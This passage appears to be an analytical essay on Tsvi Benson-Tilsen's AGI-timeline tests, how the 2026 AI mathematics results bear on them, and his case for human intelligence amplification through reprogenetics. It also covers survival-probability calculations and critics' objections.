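Angular momentum (position crossed with momentum) kept turning up in the examples. Benson-Tilsen then conceded that his test was badly specified. Physicists had studied angular momentum long before anyone defined the cross product, so it was unclear whether the experimenters should remove angular momentum as well.

Shapira (2025), in *Is AGI Really Decades Away?*, a podcast debate, pressed him on the least impressive task that AI would be unable to do within two years. The proposed task was to prove Cantor's theorem from scratch. The theorem says that no set can be paired off with the collection of all its subsets. Suppose someone claims to have a pairing f, which gives each element x a subset f(x). Define

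D = {x : x is not in f(x)}.

If D were the subset paired with some element d, then d would be in D exactly when it was not in D, which is impossible. Any language model can recite this proof, but it is hard to think of D without having learned from human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen has said that seeing a model do this would really shorten his timelines. But in an earlier discussion, he was more confident that AI would fail to reinvent most of the definitions mathematicians use than that it would fail at this one proof, since a single proof might not require inventing many concepts.

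Benson-Tilsen would be most alarmed by a model that produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them. He insists on both the quality and the rate because a simple script could print thousands of definitions in topology, and a few would be useful by luck. A language model that invented a now-standard definition of curvature before any person did would have impressed him far more. He has since conceded that models may manage some impoverished concept formation before they are anywhere near AGI.

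### What the results of 2026 change

AI made rapid progress in mathematics in 2026. In February, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to appear in training data. By August, according to Willison (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten more problems for less than $2,000 each. None of them had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without finding a solution.

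The solutions of February and August remove one reason for Benson-Tilsen's view. In 2025 he and Demski agreed that models did poorly on truly novel tasks. In Demski's experience, a model asked to prove a new theorem would usually assume what it was supposed to prove. That no longer describes the best models. The prediction about insightful science has probably failed too, at least in mathematics, since solving ten problems that had been stuck for a decade presumably took some insight.

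The prediction about concepts is still open, because in both cases the models answered questions that people had already posed. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), made the same distinction in February. He expected to lose a bet he had made against AI mathematics, but still asked whether a language model could invent the concept of a scheme, the generalised geometric object on which modern algebraic geometry rests. But proofs and concepts are not sharply separate, because hard proofs often need new definitions. Jared Lichtman, an expert on one problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, judged its proof worthy of "The Book", Paul Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. Mathematicians will know better how many new concepts the models have produced once they see which ones people adopt in later work.

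When someone asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to open problems posed by Erdős had changed his mind, he answered "very little" and added that they were hard to evaluate. He expects AI to do well on what he calls the algebraic parts of mathematics, where the concepts are in place and the remaining work is to manipulate them. He would find it alarming if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from the models' reasoning and building theories on them, though he said that even this might turn out to be possible without much progress towards general intelligence. He had asked for new concepts well before 2026, so he didn't add this requirement after the proofs appeared. But if a model could pass his most important test without changing his mind much, it is hard to say what evidence would change it.

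These successes don't show whether models could pass the tests of learning from little data, because the models that produced the proofs had trained on vast amounts of human text, which certainly included Cantor's proof.

Other sceptics had chosen tests that AI then passed. Cole Wyeth argued in the comments on the dialogue that models were hopeless at acting over long periods, and said he would change his mind if they could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. In 2026 he conceded a bet on task lengths to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and he now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not. Benson-Tilsen had told Wyeth that he did not consider the ability to act over long periods a strong sign of AGI, and that he would not be very surprised to see working robots or self-driving cars soon. The growth in task lengths is therefore weaker evidence against his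 forecast than against Wyeth's.

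## Why he chose human intelligence amplification

In his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help, Benson-Tilsen says he wishes he had started working on intelligence amplification a decade earlier, "rather than bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem". In his October 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he doubts that anyone now alive can solve that problem, because the philosophical questions are too hard to answer in the few decades that probably remain. He also thinks alignment needs insight more than money.

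That is a reason to stop working on alignment, but it doesn't show that smarter people would help. He also thinks that people want an aligned AGI because they need more intelligence than they have, and that they could meet the same need by amplifying their own. Very capable people might solve alignment. The plan could also succeed if nobody ever aligns an AGI, because people that capable might instead keep AGI banned for good, improve how societies make decisions, or develop the next round of amplification.

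### What a ban is for

He calls a halt to AGI research a top priority, but he expects some research to continue despite any ban. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) roughly divides research on AI capabilities into two kinds. "Red" research scales up proven ideas in huge data centres, which governments can find by their chips and electricity use. "Blue" research looks for new ideas about intelligence and needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. He hopes governments can ban Red research but thinks they probably can't ban Blue, which does more to bring AGI closer in the long run. A pause with nothing else under way would therefore delay AGI without stopping the research that leads to it.

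He therefore looks for "outs", a card player's word for the cards that could still save a losing hand, and he counts intelligence amplification as one. He considers alignment research by people alive today a poor out, so he puts it third on his list.

He nevertheless works on the second item rather than the first because it is more neglected. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up amplification. The numbers are rhetorical, but he is right that the most important cause isn't always the one where another person makes the most difference.

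### The options

His overview opens with a table of estimates that he repeatedly calls "made-up numbers". He gives a few other rough figures when he discusses each method.

| Method | His estimate | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering: make a baby from a cell with many gene variants linked to high IQ | About +50 IQ points | Nobody can yet reliably prepare such a cell for healthy development; the child has to grow up |
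| Editing the same variants into adults' brain cells | At best +2 or +3 standard deviations (30–45 points) | Edits miss many cells and damage DNA; the brain has already developed |
| Electrical links between brain areas or between two people | Over a million connections for links within one brain; current implants have under 10,000 | Electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
| Transplanting lab-grown neurons | More than 100 million neurons needed | Risky surgery; the new tissue may not integrate |
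| Signalling molecules that restore childlike learning | None; he has not looked into it enough | Some learning windows may have closed for good |
| Brain emulation: simulate a scanned brain on a computer | None | Poorly understood slow processes in neurons; partial success could itself be a dangerous step towards AGI |
| Tools, training and better research cultures | Too weak | Nobody can observe thinking well enough to copy or repair it |

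He dismisses sleep, brain training and most drugs as "weaksauce". He would like to see lead poisoning eliminated, but says this would do little to raise the highest level of intelligence people reach. A commenter on his March 2026 post *New cause area* pointed out that one charity can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point by removing lead. Benson-Tilsen called that fantastic, but replied that nobody can remove the same lead twice, and that humanity particularly needs more very, very smart people.

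### Why he prefers reprogenetics

The figure of 50 points comes from a short calculation. Researchers compare the genomes and test results of many people and combine thousands of small statistical effects into a polygenic score. If a score explains a fraction R² of the variation in IQ, raising it by k standard deviations should raise IQ by R × k. Benson-Tilsen takes R² to be about 1/9, slightly less than the best published score he cites, and thinks that repeated selection among cells in a dish could raise the score by 10 standard deviations. That gives

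√(1/9) × 10 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

An average child produced this way would still fall far short of his goal of seven standard deviations. But if the rest of the variation stayed normal, about one such child in 20,000 would reach it, compared with one person in a trillion today. This is one reason he wants the technology to be widely used. Another is that he doesn't know how to increase wisdom or persistence, so he hopes some of the many bright children will happen to have those too.

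The companies that sell embryo screening today offer much less. Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation that choosing among five embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by 2.5 points. Benson-Tilsen proposes many rounds of selection instead of one, so that figure doesn't refute him. Doubts about the genetic scores used to choose embryos are more damaging. If parents with certain variants also tend to send their children to better schools, the scores will count some of the schools' effect as genetic, and a child who received only the variants would gain less than predicted.

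He argues that reprogenetics probably doesn't need trials in which researchers wait to see how intelligent the children become, because billions of living people already supply the data. Testing interventions in adults, by contrast, would take months or years for each result, and practice would improve volunteers' test scores. But living people carry the genetic variants in ordinary combinations, and nobody has a score 10 standard deviations above average. A commenter on the *FAQ* objected that small effects may not keep adding up, and that side effects could take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen accepts that pushing any trait too far would endanger health. A cautious society might insist on watching a first, mildly altered generation grow up before going further.

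His case against adult methods is otherwise fairly good. A single cell is much easier to reach than an adult brain, and a developing body can compensate for some changes that an adult body can't. Parents also have reason to want reprogenetics regardless of AGI, because it could prevent disease. He admits he could easily be wrong about adults, and says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make them smarter if one existed.

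Embryo editing in practice is still far behind the plan. In June, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage for research. In September, the start-up Origin Genomics was still trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Australia, the European Union, Britain and the United States all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that the baby cannot consent and that no other method on his list is as politically contentious.

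### Would smarter people lower the risk?

More human intelligence might bring AGI sooner instead of making it safer. Benson-Tilsen gave his reasons for optimism in *HIA and X-risk part 1* in November 2025. Two months later, in part 2, he listed every reason he could think of for pessimism. No third part seems to have appeared.

He supports his optimism with the reversal test, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on human enhancement. Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AGI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one. So raising it would probably help, though he notes that this isn't really a proof.

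The answer to the first question is less obvious than he suggests. A less intelligent humanity would take longer to invent AGI. It would also take longer to solve alignment, but he thinks nobody is close to solving it anyway, so that delay might matter little. Part 2 also gives a reason to doubt the second step. Institutions that restrain dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in intelligence could weaken those institutions. If so, the present level of intelligence might be best for now, and that would not be a coincidence.

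Benson-Tilsen also argues that extra brainpower favours good outcomes, because a safe AGI takes more understanding to build than a dangerous one. But a harder task doesn't necessarily benefit more from it. Suppose AGI is 30 years of research away and alignment is 100. If smarter people double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 15 years and alignment in 50, so everyone dies sooner. Alignment research would have to speed up more than three times as much as capabilities research to finish first.

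*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Capabilities researchers can test ideas on working systems, combine them and divide the work. Alignment researchers have to absorb all the known constraints before they know where to look, and they need patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. Benson-Tilsen adds that capabilities research gains from many somewhat smarter people, while alignment gains mainly from a few extremely smart ones. The somewhat smarter people are likely to come first, because weaker methods are easier to develop. His plan therefore depends heavily on a ban that holds while the first generations grow up.

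His next reason is that if millions of geniuses were already creating abundance, such as by curing cancer and ageing, people would have less motive to gamble on an AGI that promised the same. He later guessed that this effect was not very large, because many people who build AI want money, power or status. A company could also expect to copy an AGI as often as it liked, which it can't do with a genius.

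He also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood is frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, and he thinks a sufficiently able researcher would react to AGI the same way. Today's researchers would also find it harder to keep up their morale if nearly everyone who was plainly more competent than them warned against building AGI.

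The evidence so far is discouraging. A commenter on part 2 noted that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking it through, but expected to keep valuing amplification highly. Seeing the danger may not be enough to stop people from building AI either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in systems they don't understand, and his company continues to build such systems.

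### Values and access

Benson-Tilsen worries less about values drifting in children with edited genomes than in brain emulations, because the children would still have human brains and human upbringings. He does list ways their values could go wrong. The first parents to use the technology might be unusually reckless or might enlist their children in their own causes. Children who grew up as the cleverest people around might become overconfident. He compares a gain in intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old suddenly having an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Creating many gifted people in the hope that some will be wise would also produce unwise ones.

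Unequal access would be unfair, and it would also undermine his argument. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he reasons that amplification helps the majority restrain reckless people if nearly everyone can get it, but that a minority with sole access might escape regulation. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, writes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology, he paused for a long time and said he hadn't thought that much about it. Some of the investors, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, also fund AI.

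He does have partial proposals, such as making the methods cheaper, improving scores for people of all ancestries, and having outside auditors check that clinics don't pressure parents. He distinguishes this programme from eugenics because he wants parents to choose, rather than someone in power deciding which traits are good. One commenter on *New cause area* objected that Benson-Tilsen is not in charge of society, and that if Bulgarians used the technology and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians might come to treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that the children would vary too much to form a distinct class, but he allowed that the risk might be greater than he thought.

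### Are the critics insincere?

In part 1, Benson-Tilsen says he sometimes doubts that people who say amplification would increase the risk really believe it. He argues that if society reliably turns intelligence to bad ends, they should be spending all their time finding out why and fixing it, and most of them aren't.

The charge is unfair, because a critic only has to think that extra intelligence would speed up AGI research more than alignment, not that society is perverse. Many people who worry about that already work on AI regulation, which is an attempt to fix the problem. Others may believe the objection but be better suited to another job. The best reply to the charge is Benson-Tilsen's own part 2, where he sincerely looked for objections and found some that gave him "real pause".

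### Is there time?

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* that appears to be his, he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible in 5 to 10 years. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to become researchers. Another commenter guessed 50 years in all, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up first.

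If AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen gives AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2050, which is roughly 0.9 percent a year. He uses the other two rates to show what follows from shorter timelines.

| Years until enhanced people can help | 0.9% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
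| 25 (5 to develop, 20 to grow up) | 79% | 28% | 7% |
| 35 (10 to develop, 25 to grow up) | 72% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 50 (a test generation first) | 63% | 8% | 0.5% |

On his own timeline, enhanced people would probably arrive before AGI. If AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, they almost certainly would not, unless someone stopped AGI research. A complete 20-year halt would raise the chance that they arrive before AGI from 2.5 percent (the middle row) to about 21 percent, which shows why he wants the halt first.

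He argues in the *FAQ* that speeding up amplification is worthwhile even on short timelines. If enhanced people saved the world in year 40 instead of year 50, the risk would fall by the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived between those dates:

- at 5 percent a year, 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points;
- at 10 percent a year, 0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 1 percentage point.

Raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point is worth a great deal. But the calculation assumes that the enhanced people are certain to succeed, so the benefit halves if they have only a 50% chance. Ten years is also a large acceleration for one small field to achieve.

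Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, thinks germline engineering is one of the few viable ways to solve alignment. But he doubted that it would gain much traction before AGI arrives, as he wrote in his notes introducing his debate with Benson-Tilsen on timelines (Doom Debates, 2025). A commenter on *New cause area* went further, arguing that direct work on alignment was more tractable. The commenter suggested that present researchers could make a safe AI first and then use it to develop amplification faster, with reprogenetics as a hedge in case they failed.

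Suppose today's researchers could solve alignment in 15 years or not at all, while enhanced people were certain to solve it in 35. At Benson-Tilsen's rate, today's researchers would need about an 83 percent chance of success to give equal odds of survival. At 10 percent a year, they would need only about 12 percent, and less if the enhanced people might fail too. Benson-Tilsen says solving alignment quickly is not feasible, so he would choose amplification at either rate.
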